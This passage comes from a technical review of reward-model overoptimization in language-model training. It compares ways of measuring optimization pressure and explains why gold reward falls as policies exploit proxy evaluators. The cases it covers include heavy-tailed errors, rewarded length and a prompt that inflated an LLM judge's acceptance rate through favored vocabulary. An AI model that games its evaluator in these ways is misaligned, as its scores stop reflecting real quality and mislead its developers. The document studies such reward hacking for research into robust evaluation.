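Training steps are easy to count and always increase. They measure compute, which is useful to a developer who wants to know how long a fixed training recipe can run. But how far the policy moves per step depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the evaluator. Coste and colleagues ran most of their policies for 3,000 steps, but ran those trained against their 1.3-billion-parameter reward models for 6,000 because optimization against the large models was slower. If they had stopped every run at 3,000 steps, some of the large models' apparent robustness would have come from slower training. The number of samples n avoids this problem because the policy never changes, but it applies only to best-of-n.

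Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both optimize proxy reward, which makes it a natural common axis. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike than they had against KL. Reinforcement learning still needed a larger proxy gain at first to match the gold reward of best-of-n, but it later reached a higher peak.

Proxy reward is hard to compare across evaluators because their scales can differ. An evaluator that halves all of the baseline's scores ranks every answer as before, so best-of-n picks the same answers and gold reward follows the same course, but the peak moves to half its former position on a proxy-reward axis. Gao and colleagues reduced this problem by rescaling each proxy so that its predicted preferences matched the gold model's on a validation set. This gives the proxies a common unit for ordinary answers, but the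 unit may not hold for the strange answers found late in optimization, where a baseline and a hardened evaluator should differ most. If the hardened evaluator correctly gives no reward to an exploit, its proxy gain also stops growing sooner, so its curve covers less of the axis.

Proxy reward is better suited to examining a single evaluator. Plotting true reward against proxy reward shows how much true reward rises with each increase in proxy reward, and where it starts to fall as proxy reward keeps rising.

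### Rare outputs, chi-squared divergence and coverage

Suppose that the initial policy produces some harmful output once in a billion answers, and that optimization raises this to one in a hundred while all other answers keep their relative proportions. The KL divergence is about 0.15 nats, which is less than the formula gives for best-of-2. If the harmful output has a true reward 500 points below average, the policy's average true reward falls by about 5 points, even though the policy has barely changed as measured by KL divergence.

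Chi-squared divergence, written χ², registers such a change. It is the average over the policy's answers of the probability ratio itself, minus 1:

χ² = average of [π(y|x) / π_init(y|x) − 1] over answers y sampled from π

In the example, the harmful output has become 10 million times as likely and makes up 1% of answers, so χ² is about 100,000. KL uses the logarithm of that ratio, which is only about 16. The difference between the two measures matters most when an evaluator's errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are not extremely rare.

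Best-of-n draws only n samples, so it can make no answer more than n times as likely. To raise a one-in-a-billion output to 1%, it needs at least 10 million samples, for which the formula gives a KL of 15 nats. Reinforcement learning has no such limit and could in principle raise the output to the same probability with a KL of 0.15 nats. If answers do not repeat, the ranks used earlier give χ² = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) for best-of-n. For large n this is about n/2, so χ² grows in proportion to n, whereas KL grows with the logarithm of n.

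Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used χ² to prove a limit on how badly optimization can go. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward over the initial policy's answers, and measure both gains in standard deviations under that policy. For any optimized policy that gives no answers the initial policy could never give,

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²))

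The proof starts from the difference between the proxy and ρ times the true reward, which has variance 1 − ρ² under the initial policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, no policy can raise the average of any quantity by more than that quantity's initial standard deviation times √χ². This difference can therefore account for at most √((1 − ρ²) χ²) of the proxy gain, and true reward must account for the rest.

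The guarantee weakens quickly as optimization increases. If proxy scores follow a bell curve, best-of-10 has a proxy gain of 1.54 standard deviations and a χ² of 4.3, so the theorem guarantees some improvement only when the correlation ρ exceeds 0.67. Best-of-1,000 has a proxy gain of 3.24 standard deviations and a χ² of 499, which raises the required correlation to 0.99. An evaluator with a lower correlation may still improve the policy, since the theorem describes the worst case.

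Coverage, a closely related idea, describes how well the initial policy's answers represent those of another policy, and one common measure of it is χ² + 1. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) contains a constructed case in which best-of-n falls short of the best policy by at least 0.95 √(nε²/32), where ε is the size of the reward model's error. In this case, the initial policy gives a damaging answer with probability at least 3/n, so the n samples include that answer more than 95% of the time. The shortfall grows with √n, at the same rate as √χ² in the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues. In the worst case, then, the damage from best-of-n grows with χ² and not with KL. Neither result predicts where the peak will come for an ordinary reward model, whose errors are not designed to be as harmful as possible.

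Laidlaw and colleagues also tried χ² as a drift penalty in a gold-and-proxy experiment. The initial policy had a gold reward of 16.37, and training with no penalty lowered it to 9.16. At the best strength for each penalty, the median gold reward over five runs was 16.81 with KL and 16.94 with χ². The 0.13 difference is about half the standard deviation across the KL runs (0.27), so the experiment is weak evidence that χ² allows a higher peak.

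Their other experiments raise a further problem for tasks with many steps. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy could choose each dose much as the initial policy would and still bring the patient to very different glucose levels, because small differences accumulated. Penalizing the KL between the policies' choices did not improve on the initial policy. Penalizing the divergence between their occupancy measures, the distributions of states and actions they reached, worked much better. The two kinds of distance are the same for a language model that gives one answer to one prompt, but they can differ for a model that holds a long conversation or uses tools. The KL of individual replies would therefore be a poor measure of optimization in those settings.

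### Progress toward a plateau

Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, rescale the reward axis so that each run goes from 0 to 1. They fit a curve to the reward R(t), which gives a starting value R₀ and a plateau R∞, and define progress as

u(t) = (R(t) − R₀) / (R∞ − R₀)

They then plot progress on held-out problems against progress on training problems. The points lie on the diagonal if the two rewards approach their plateaus together, and below it if the held-out reward lags. The rescaling removes differences in speed and units, so runs with different models can appear on the same plot.

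Two of the three models trained on grade-school mathematics with four sampled answers per prompt fell well below the diagonal, which Ghosh and colleagues interpret as reward hacking. The evidence is thin because every value of u depends on a fitted plateau, and the fits to held-out reward at that setting were poor, explaining between 55% and 69% of the variation. Their training reward also checks the final answer against the correct one, so a lag on held-out problems could be ordinary overfitting to the training problems rather than a flaw in the evaluator.

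The normalization removes too much information for comparing evaluators. Dividing each gold curve by its own plateau sets every plateau to 1, which erases any differences in their heights. A gold curve that rises and then falls has no plateau to divide by. Using training progress only for the horizontal axis preserves the heights, but a hardened evaluator that slows the proxy and gold curves equally will then seem to have changed nothing.

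### Trajectories and frontiers

Two plots with the same axes can show either a trajectory or a frontier. In a trajectory, the points are successive checkpoints of a single training run. In a frontier, each point is the end of a separate run, and the runs differ in the strength of the drift penalty. A weaker penalty gives a point further from the initial policy.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, plot frontiers. They trained for a fixed number of steps at each penalty strength, which they judged roughly enough for convergence. They object to the trajectories of Coste and colleagues because a policy that passes through some KL during training may not be the best policy at that KL. Longer training with a suitable penalty might find another policy at the same KL with a higher reward.

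The objection is clearly right about proxy reward. In the bell-curve example, the most proxy reward available at each KL is s√(2 KL), and a policy in mid-training can be anywhere below that. Best-of-n stays close to this maximum. At n = 1,000, its proxy gain is 3.24 standard deviations, compared with a maximum of 3.44 at the same KL. Beirami and colleagues also found that best-of-n came very close to the optimal trade-off in small worked examples. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning may therefore differ on a KL axis partly because best-of-n is near-optimal, while some of the KL in reinforcement learning comes from irrelevant changes.

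The objection applies less clearly to gold reward, because a policy with more proxy reward at the same KL may simply have exploited the evaluator more. The most direct evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who trained policies with several penalty strengths. A penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but not the gold reward. Runs with a penalty followed the same gold curve as runs without one and stopped partway along it once the KL had converged, so the penalty affected gold reward in the same way as early stopping. If this holds generally, trajectories and frontiers show the same gold curve, but Gao and colleagues caution that the result may be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

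Plotting a KL-penalized run against training steps can also be misleading. Once the KL has converged, gold reward levels off because the policy has stopped changing, and the flat line looks like one produced by a robust evaluator. Plotting the KL alongside gold reward distinguishes the two cases. If the KL is still growing while gold reward holds steady, the evaluator is robust to the further optimization. If both are flat, the curve is censored, meaning the run doesn't show what would happen to gold reward at a higher KL.

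A frontier is the fairer comparison for measuring stretch, because a trajectory mixes the quality of the evaluator with the efficiency of training. A hardened evaluator with a smoother score might waste less KL during training, so its peak could occur at a lower KL even if it tolerated the same amount of exploitation. The definition in Aouad et al. uses a frontier, since its optimized policy is the one with the highest proxy reward within a KL budget. The drawback is that each point on a frontier requires a full training run. If the number of steps is fixed, it may also be too small for the runs with the weakest penalties, whose policies have the furthest to move, so the high-KL end of the frontier can consist of unfinished trajectories.

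### Which claims each axis can support

The table lists what a researcher can conclude from a curve's horizontal position on each axis.

| Axis | Can support | Cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Number of samples, n | How much best-of-n sampling an evaluator withstands before gold reward falls | Claims about reinforcement learning |
| Best-of-n KL formula | The same claims as n, on a compressed scale | Comparison with measured KL where answers often repeat |
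| Measured KL or its square root | How far one optimizer can move the policy before the decline, under different evaluators | Which of two optimizers applied more pressure, or whether rare harmful outputs have become common |
| Average of ½ℓ² over whole answers | The same claims as measured KL, for small distances | Stretch factors at large distances |
| Training steps | How long a fixed training recipe can run before the decline | Whether the evaluator tolerates more movement or only slows it |
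| Proxy-reward gain | Comparison of optimizers against one evaluator, and how much of a promised gain is real | Stretch factors between evaluators with different scales |
| χ² or coverage | Worst-case limits on lost reward, including losses from rare outputs | Where an ordinary evaluator's peak will come |
| Normalized training progress | Whether held-out reward lags behind training reward | How far or how fast the policy moved |

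## Why does true reward fall, and does it have to?

An inaccurate evaluator does not always make true reward fall. If its errors are random noise that follows a bell curve, true reward keeps rising however hard a policy optimizes. True reward falls only when the errors are of a different kind. The kind of error also affects whether making the evaluator more robust delays the peak, raises it, or both.

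### Noise alone produces no peak

Suppose an answer's proxy reward is its gold reward X plus an independent error Z, and that both follow bell curves among the initial policy's answers. Gao and colleagues prove that answers with a proxy reward of r then have an average gold reward of

E[X] + (r − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where E is an average and Var a variance. The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. If gold and noise both have variance 1, the fraction is one half. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then 1 point better than average, and the other point is luck. An answer that scores 4 points above average is 2 points better. The relation is a straight line, so a higher score always means a better answer on average.

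Reducing the noise makes the line steeper. With noise of variance 0.25, the fraction is 0.8, and the answer that scores 2 points above average is 1.6 points better. The same is true on an axis of distance d, where the most proxy reward a policy can gain is √2 d times the standard deviation of the scores. If gold has variance 1 and noise has variance v, multiplying by the fraction gives a gold gain of

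√2 d × 1/√(1 + v)

The factor 1/√(1 + v) is the evaluator's selection efficiency, which equals the correlation between proxy and gold. No value of v produces a peak, so c and h are undefined. A less noisy evaluator reaches every level of gold reward earlier, at a smaller distance.

The best policy under a drift penalty of strength β multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β). When r is the sum of the gold reward X and independent noise Z, this factor is exp(X/β) times exp(Z/β), and the second term has no effect on the distribution of X. At a given β, the noise therefore leaves the gold reward unchanged and only raises the KL divergence, because the policy also shifts toward answers whose errors happen to raise r. This holds for any noise distribution for which exp(Z/β) has a finite average.

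### Features that stop predicting quality

Gao and colleagues' gold curves did fall, so they conclude that their proxies' errors must include something other than this kind of noise. They think the main cause is that the reward model misjudges text unlike its training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the reward model learns to reward length, and its score keeps rising after extra length has stopped helping. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), gives the same explanation.

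In their fitted curve R(d) = d(a − b d), and in the version for reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues interpret the linear coefficient a as a measure of noise-like error and attribute the decline coefficient b mostly to failure outside the training distribution. Proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to d, so the gap between its slope and a is the part of the optimization that selects for noise. A feature that accompanies quality without causing it would affect a rather than b. If informative answers happen to be longer, for example, padding an answer wastes optimization without making the answer worse.

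This is an interpretation of fitted numbers, since no experiment in the paper varies one kind of error while holding the other fixed. It does lead to a prediction, however. Suppose developers divide a run of length d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each round. If every round has the same a and b, and distances add up across rounds, the total gain under reinforcement learning is k times R(d/k), or

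d(a − b ln d + b ln k)

This curve peaks at k times the original distance and k times the original height, so c = h = k. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds. It assumes that there is as much left to improve in the last round as in the first.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Whether or Where?* that unfamiliar input can cause a decline. They collected 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and had reward models score them with and without the question. With the question, no curve showed a statistically supported decline. When a reward model called Tulu scored the answers alone, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had fallen 6 percentage points by n = 256. The decline disappeared when they masked the question but kept its place in the input. This suggests that the unusual format caused the decline, rather than the lack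 of information about the problem.

### How the tail of the error matters

Independent noise can also produce a peak if extreme errors are common enough. The table shows why by giving the chance that an answer with a gold reward of 1 receives a particular score, divided by the chance that an answer with a gold reward of 0 receives the same score. The three columns assume a normal error, a Laplace error (whose probability falls exponentially on both sides), and an error from Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which has a heavy tail.

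| Score | Normal | Laplace | Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 245 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 100 | about 10⁴³ | 2.7 | 1.04 |

When the reward model's errors are normally distributed, a higher score is always stronger evidence that an answer is good. With Laplace errors, the evidence eventually stops getting stronger as the score rises. With heavy-tailed errors, a score of 100 is almost always the result of an unusually large error, and the answer is hardly more likely to be good than one picked at random.

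Gui and colleagues prove the corresponding results for best-of-n when true reward has an upper and a lower limit. As n grows, true reward rises toward its maximum with normal errors, levels off below the maximum with Laplace errors, and returns to the initial policy's average with heavy-tailed errors. In the heavy-tailed case, it must therefore peak somewhere if any n improves on a single sample. So whether true reward declines depends on the tail of the error distribution, and where it declines depends on the correlation between proxy and true reward. In their simulations with up to 512 samples, t distributions with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom produced a decline at all six correlations they tried. With 30 degrees of freedom, the curve was still rising at n = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall.

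Heavy tails also weaken KL divergence as a safeguard. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with a heavy-tailed error, some policies have enormous proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from the initial policy, but no more true reward than it. Suppose an error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A policy can make errors above 1,000 appear once in a thousand answers instead of once in a billion. This adds at least 1 to the average proxy reward but increases KL divergence by only 0.013 nats, and the same gain requires even less at higher thresholds. If the probability were e^(−t) instead, the same gain would require about 1 nat, and raising the threshold would not reduce that.

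No limit on KL divergence can exclude such policies, though training may not find them. A bounded reward function would remove the problem, but clipping rewards can cause other problems. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would learn to ignore huge gains and losses. But they also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true reward, relaxing the KL penalty raises true reward without limit, as long as true reward has no upper bound.

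Tests by Kwa and colleagues suggest that heavy-tailed error is not the usual cause of overoptimization in language models. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, gave to 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best of these in 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in proxy reward. The tests covered two reward models and measured the tail of the score, which is only indirect evidence about the tail of the error. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the declines Gao and colleagues observed probably occurred because error and true reward were not independent, although they acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models might have heavier tails than open ones.

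### Errors that depend on quality

A light-tailed error that averages zero at every level of quality can still cause a decline if it varies more for some answers than for others. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which gold reward follows a standard bell curve. Answers with gold rewards between −1 and 1 receive an error with standard deviation 2, and all other answers are scored without error. Answers that score 2 have an average gold reward of 0.87, but answers that score 4 average only 0.29, because an answer between −1 and 1 with a large positive error is much more common than an answer with a gold reward of 4. At still higher scores the average slowly rises toward 1, because the better answers within that range need a smaller error to reach a high score. Kwa and colleagues mistakenly give the limit as 0.

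Gui and colleagues prove a general version for normal errors. As n grows, best-of-n ends up choosing answers from the quality level with the largest errors. If that level is below average, best-of-n does worse than picking an answer at random. In the simulation with the largest decline, it had already fallen below random choice. True reward also declined with an evaluator that ranked 83% of pairs correctly, so accuracy on ordinary comparisons does not rule out a decline.

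For problems with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. If correct answers have the higher average score but incorrect ones have the larger spread, accuracy rises and then falls. The highest incorrect score catches up at roughly

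n\* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. Accuracy peaks before this point. With a difference of 1 in the means and 0.5 in the standard deviations, n\* is about 7. If hardening reduces the difference in standard deviations to 0.25, n\* becomes about 3,000. That is roughly a doubling on a scale of √(ln n), which is close to d when n is large.

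*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. It shows that the tail of the error determines which form occurs. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence and constructs a case in which large errors go with low true reward. In that case, a lighter tail makes true reward fall faster, which is the opposite of its effect under independence.

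### Four shapes

Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four possible curves for true reward under best-of-n. If true reward changes direction at most once along the proxy's ranking, two facts identify the curve. The first is whether true reward improves from one sample to two, which happens exactly when it is positively correlated with the proxy's ranking. The second is whether it rises or falls at very large n, which depends only on its direction at the top of the ranking. The last column gives the equivalent conditions for correct and incorrect answers whose scores follow bell curves, based on the analysis by Yano and colleagues.

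| Curve | Correlation with ranking | True reward at the top | Scores of correct answers, compared with incorrect ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | Positive | Rising | Higher mean, equal or larger spread |
| Rise then fall | Positive | Falling | Higher mean, smaller spread |
| Immediate fall | Negative | Falling | Lower mean, equal or smaller spread |
| Fall then rise | Negative | Rising | Lower mean, larger spread |

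To predict how the curve starts, Khalaf and colleagues instead check whether true reward rises at the bottom of the ranking. This check can give the wrong answer. Suppose that true reward at position q is q − 1.5q², which rises over the lowest third of the ranking and falls over the rest. Their test predicts that true reward will rise and then fall. But true reward averages 0 for a single sample and −0.08 for the best of two, and it keeps falling as more samples are drawn.

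Gui and colleagues also prove that the best-of-n curve can have fewer turning points than true reward has along the ranking, but never more. If true reward rises steadily along the ranking, it therefore also rises steadily with n, however large the evaluator's errors are. One example is the proxy in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that overrates every answer by the same constant. That paper also mentions an evaluator that was exploited without any fall in quality. A revised prompt raised the share of explanations that a language-model judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge favored, while the system's precision at finding defects stayed the same.

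If the evaluator's fault affects only its highest scores, a decline may not appear until n is large. The best of n answers comes from the top 0.1% of the ranking about 1% of the time when n = 10, but 63% of the time when n = 1,000. Shrinking the faulty region to the top 0.01% would delay the damage until n was about ten times as large. The policy would gain more from the sound part of the ranking before then, so the peak would be higher as well as later.

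Gui and colleagues tested reward models on existing sets of answers to problems with checkable solutions. They found few declines in true reward, all in code generation. But the sets had only 32 answers per prompt, so many of the curves may stop too early to show a decline.

### A toy ensemble

Averaging an ensemble of reward models reduces their independent errors but not the errors they share. In a simple example, gold reward has variance 1 among the initial policy's answers, each reward model makes an independent error with variance 1, and all of them share a further error with variance 0.25. The average of k models then has a total error variance of 0.25 + 1/k, where the 1/k comes from the independent errors.

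| Models | Error variance | Selection efficiency | Gold gain from best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 2.08 |
| Unlimited | 0.25 | 0.89 | 2.24 |

A perfect evaluator would raise gold reward by 2.51. Even an unlimited ensemble would raise it by less, because its members share some error. But none of these evaluators makes gold reward decline, because their errors are all normally distributed and independent of gold reward.

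Now add a feature that every model misjudges in the same way. Let f be the length of an answer relative to the usual length, with variance 1 and independent of everything else. Every model adds 0.5f to its score, but answers that are too long or too short actually lose 0.5f² of gold reward. The policy with the most proxy reward for its KL divergence raises the average of the original gold reward by some amount t and the average of f by 0.5t, where t grows as the drift penalty weakens. The gold gain is then

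t − 0.5(0.5t)² = t − 0.125t²

which peaks at t = 4 with a height of 2. The number of models does not appear in this formula. It affects only the KL divergence, which is (t²/2)(1.5 + 1/k).

| Models | Peak height | KL at the peak (nats) | Distance d at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 4.47 |
| 5 | 2 | 13.6 | 3.69 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 12 | 3.46 |

Averaging five reward models instead of using one brings the peak closer (c = 0.82) but leaves its height unchanged (h = 1), and true reward still declines. Because the averaged scores are less noisy, less of the policy's KL divergence goes toward responses that scored well by luck, and more goes toward both quality and length. At d = 8, the policy trained against one model still has a gain of 0.76, while the policy trained against five has fallen to −0.73.

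If each of the five models instead misjudges a different feature, averaging cuts the reward for each feature to a fifth. Harm grows with the square of the shift, so each feature does a twenty-fifth of the harm at a given t, and the five together do a fifth of what it was. The peak becomes five times as high and comes at 3.9 times the distance. How closely real ensembles resemble either case depends on how many mistakes their members share.

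In the same model, if a single reward model is trained to reward length half as much, with a weight of 0.25, the peak is 4 times as high and comes at 3.8 times the distance. If a developer instead adds random noise to the scores, raising the variance of the reward model's individual noise from 1 to 8.5, the peak comes at twice the distance but is no higher, so the added noise only delays the decline.

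This complicates Gao and colleagues' interpretation of the two coefficients. The toy curve has exactly their best-of-n form, with a = √2/s and b = 0.25/s², where s² is the variance of the scores. More noise reduces both coefficients, so a smaller b may mean only that the evaluator is noisier. The ratio b/a² stays at 0.125 whatever the noise, and falls only when the models reward length less. The peak height, a²/(4b), depends only on this ratio, so comparing peak heights is a better test of whether hardening has reduced the exploit.

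### Predictions for stretch and lift

In reinforcement learning, a delay can also appear when progress is measured in training steps. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that training can shift probability to a common but mediocre answer before it finds the best one. An evaluator that scores the mediocre answer too low can therefore speed up the gain in true reward, while one that gives bad answers mediocre scores can slow the gain without causing a decline. Correcting or introducing such errors can change c on an axis of training steps while h stays at 1.

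The other predictions below are for distance d, except that the heavy-tail results are for best-of-n.

| Source of error | Effect of hardening | Stretch factor c | Lift factor h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent normal noise | Less noise | Undefined, since there is no peak | Undefined, but gold reward is higher at every distance |
| Independent heavy-tailed noise | Less noise, same type of tail | Above 1 | Above 1 |
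| Independent heavy-tailed noise | A normal tail instead | Undefined, since the decline disappears | Above 1 if measurement continues far enough |
| Shared exploit plus noise | Less noise | Below 1 | 1 |
| Shared exploit plus noise | Less reward for the exploit | Above 1 | Above 1, by a similar factor |
| Separate exploits in each ensemble member | Averaging | Above 1 | Above 1, by a similar or larger factor |
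| Failure far from the training data | Fresh comparisons in k rounds | k | k |

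## What do larger reward models and more preference data do to the curve?

Most published measurements suggest that a larger reward model, or one trained on more comparisons, both raises and delays the peak of gold reward. The size of the increase is less certain, because few papers report where the peak lies and some experiments stop before reaching it.

### Larger reward models

Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the same 90,000 comparisons and optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one. They also tried two smaller reward models but left them out because both did little better than guessing and did not fit the trend.

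Their fitted curve for reinforcement learning is R(d) = d(a − b ln d). One value of a worked for every size of reward model, while b fell steadily as the reward model grew. Since the peak is at exp(a/b − 1) and its height is b times that distance,

h = c × (new b / old b)

The new b is smaller, so the peak's height always grows by less than its location d. Both grow as long as the peaks lie beyond d = 1, which is a very short distance for reinforcement learning.

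Gao and colleagues show their fitted coefficients only in plots, so the numbers in this table are invented. In the table, a stays at 1 and b falls in equal steps.

| b | Peak location, d | KL at the peak (nats) | Peak height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 |
| 0.25 | 20.1 | 403 | 5.0 |
| 0.20 | 54.6 | 2,981 | 10.9 |

From the first row to the second, the peak becomes 1.62 times as high and comes at 1.95 times the distance. The larger reward model therefore makes a better policy attainable here, but a reader who looked only at the delay would overestimate the improvement, especially on a KL axis, where the peak is 3.8 times as far out.

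This conclusion depends heavily on a staying constant. If a had dropped from 1 to 0.88 while b fell from 0.30 to 0.25, the peak would have moved out by a factor of 1.2, but its height would have stayed at 3.1. A 12% drop in a would therefore be enough to eliminate a large rise in the peak. Gao and colleagues describe a as nearly independent of reward-model size, which supports the conclusion but leaves some room for error. They also found, without relying on the formula, that larger reward models gave better gold scores overall.

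The table's last row shows why extending the trend very far is unreliable. The coefficients followed roughly logarithmic trends, so each tenfold increase in parameters lowered b by about the same amount. Equal decreases in b raise the peak by larger and larger amounts, and after enough of them b reaches zero and the formula has no peak. The trend covers a thousandfold range of reward model sizes, all smaller than the gold model.

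For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with reward model size. As shown earlier, h is c times the ratio of the new a to the old one, so if a larger reward model also has a higher a, the height of its peak grows by a larger factor than the distance to it. But even 60,000 samples reach only d = 3.2, so any peak the formula puts beyond that distance is a prediction.

### Larger judges for creative writing

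*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) varied the size of a generative reward model, a language model that reads two answers and writes down which is better. The gold judge had 32 billion parameters and was trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with the higher-voted story in each pair labeled as better. Smaller judges, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, were trained on the gold judge's verdicts. Each smaller judge was then used to train a 4-billion-parameter policy by online direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the policy writes two stories for a prompt, the judge picks one, and the update makes the chosen story more probable relative to the other.

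Every 10 steps, they used the gold judge to rate the policy on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss. Some judges gave only a verdict, while the "Thinking" judges reasoned in writing first. These are the highest ratings for five of the runs, which lasted about 460 steps.

| Judge | Highest gold Elo | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, verdict only | 1,488 | 420 |
| 8B, verdict only | 1,549 | 460 |
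| 14B, verdict only | 1,719 | 430 |
| 8B, Thinking | 1,507 | 460 |
| 14B, Thinking | 1,451 | 440 |

The best policy trained with the 14B verdict-only judge has an Elo rating of 1,719, compared with 1,488 for the best one trained with the 4B judge. This 231-point lead corresponds to winning 79% of comparisons. The ratio of the two ratings is not a lift factor, because the zero of an Elo scale is arbitrary, like that of a reward model.

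All these ratings come near the end of training, so the curves may well be censored. They still rule out a pure delay in training steps, because the 14B curve would then pass through the same ratings as the 4B curve, only later, and couldn't be above everything the 4B curve had reached by the same step. But the larger judge may simply have moved the policy along the same curve faster, and the 4B run may have reached 1,719 if it had continued. The KL measurements can't settle this, because Raychev and colleagues had only smoothed or incompletely documented values, some of them negative, and declined to draw quantitative conclusions from them.

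The Thinking judges provide a better test because one of their curves turned down. With the 4B Thinking judge, gold Elo peaked around step 320 and then fell, while the judge's own ratings of the policy kept rising. Going by the reported gap between the two 4B judges, that peak was about 1,350 on the table's scale. The policy trained with the 8B Thinking judge had reached 1,507 by the end of the run, so the larger judge seems to have raised the peak.

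The evidence is still weak because each configuration had only one training run. Raychev and colleagues resampled the stored comparisons to get 95% intervals for similar differences between peaks. The intervals were about 130 to 415 points wide, and they don't include variation between training runs. The 14B Thinking judge also did slightly worse than the 8B one, so Thinking judges improved less consistently with size.

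### More comparisons

To test the effect of data, Gao and colleagues fixed the reward model at 12 million parameters and varied the number of comparisons it was trained on. With best-of-n, they also tried every combination of model size and data size. More data gave higher gold reward and less overoptimization, but the coefficients a and b did not show the clean trends they had shown with model size.

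Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size learned almost nothing. A reward model that guesses has an average loss of ln 2, or 0.693. After 2,000 comparisons the loss was 0.686, and after 8,000 it was 0.655. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered the loss only to 0.684 and did not improve gold reward at all, so the models were limited by the number of distinct comparisons, not by training steps. Above the threshold, every size improved with more data, and larger models generally improved faster. The threshold itself hardly changed with model size, though Gao and colleagues warn that this contradicts some of their other internal results and may be peculiar to this setup.

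If larger models and larger datasets both help by making the reward model more accurate, then two reward models with the same validation loss should withstand the same amount of optimization, whatever their size or amount of training data. Gao and colleagues proposed this and found weak evidence for it. They compared gold reward at only one point on each curve, n = 1,000, so their test does not show whether equally accurate reward models have peaks of the same height.

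Later results count against the general rule that whatever improves a reward model's accuracy also raises the peak. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4B Thinking judge at several stages of its training and used each version to train a policy. The version that agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of story pairs produced a better policy than a later version that agreed on 82.3%. Thinking judges were also more accurate than verdict-only judges at every size, yet their policies had lower peaks in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were trained by different methods, so this difference doesn't contradict the narrower claim that accuracy predicts robustness among reward models trained in the same way.

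Coste and colleagues varied model size and data too, but they report the gold reward at the end of a fixed optimization budget, so their results don't distinguish a higher peak from a later one.

### A square-root-log law

Aouad and colleagues measured how peak height depends on the amount of data. Peak height is the highest average gold gain a reward model reaches under best-of-n, with n up to 8,192. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them off, which gave 300 comparisons per prompt and 300,000 in total. They then trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on increasingly large subsets of these comparisons, starting with 600.

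Peak gain rose roughly linearly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the 0.6B reward models, this fit accounted for 99.2% of the variation among the ten peaks (R² = 0.992). A fit linear in ln M was almost as good, with an R² of 0.990, while fits linear in √M and M reached 0.803 and 0.571. So the returns to data diminish very quickly, and gain is clearly not linear in M or √M over this range.

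The choice between √(ln M) and ln M is much less clear. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(ln M) is nearly linear in ln M, so if the two curves share their endpoints, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise. √(ln M) fit significantly better for the 1.7B and 4B models, but the difference was not significant for the 0.6B models.

The pattern held under two changes to the experiment. In one, Aouad and colleagues drew labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of them. The fits became slightly looser, with an R² at 0.6B of 0.951 for √(ln M) and 0.954 for ln M. In the other, they replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting, which weights the 8,192 answers to each prompt by the exponential of their proxy scores, and the results were nearly the same. Tilting approximates what reinforcement learning with a drift penalty would produce if it worked perfectly.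 However, both methods only choose among the initial policy's answers, so the results may not carry over to actual training.

These results show no sign of a threshold near 2,000 comparisons. The ten reward models were evenly spaced in √(ln M), so about three of them were trained on 2,000 comparisons or fewer. A flat stretch in that range would have made the fit poor. Modern pretrained models may need fewer examples than the 12-million-parameter model of Gao and colleagues.

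The rise in peak gain combines the effects of more comparisons, more varied prompts and longer training. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Training made one pass through the data in batches of 600, so the reward model's weights were updated once with the smallest dataset and 500 times with the largest. Gao and colleagues separated the effect of longer training from that of more data by repeating the same comparisons, and this check would be easy to add here.

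### Where the ceiling comes from

The square-root-log form comes from the theoretical limit on average gold gain described earlier,
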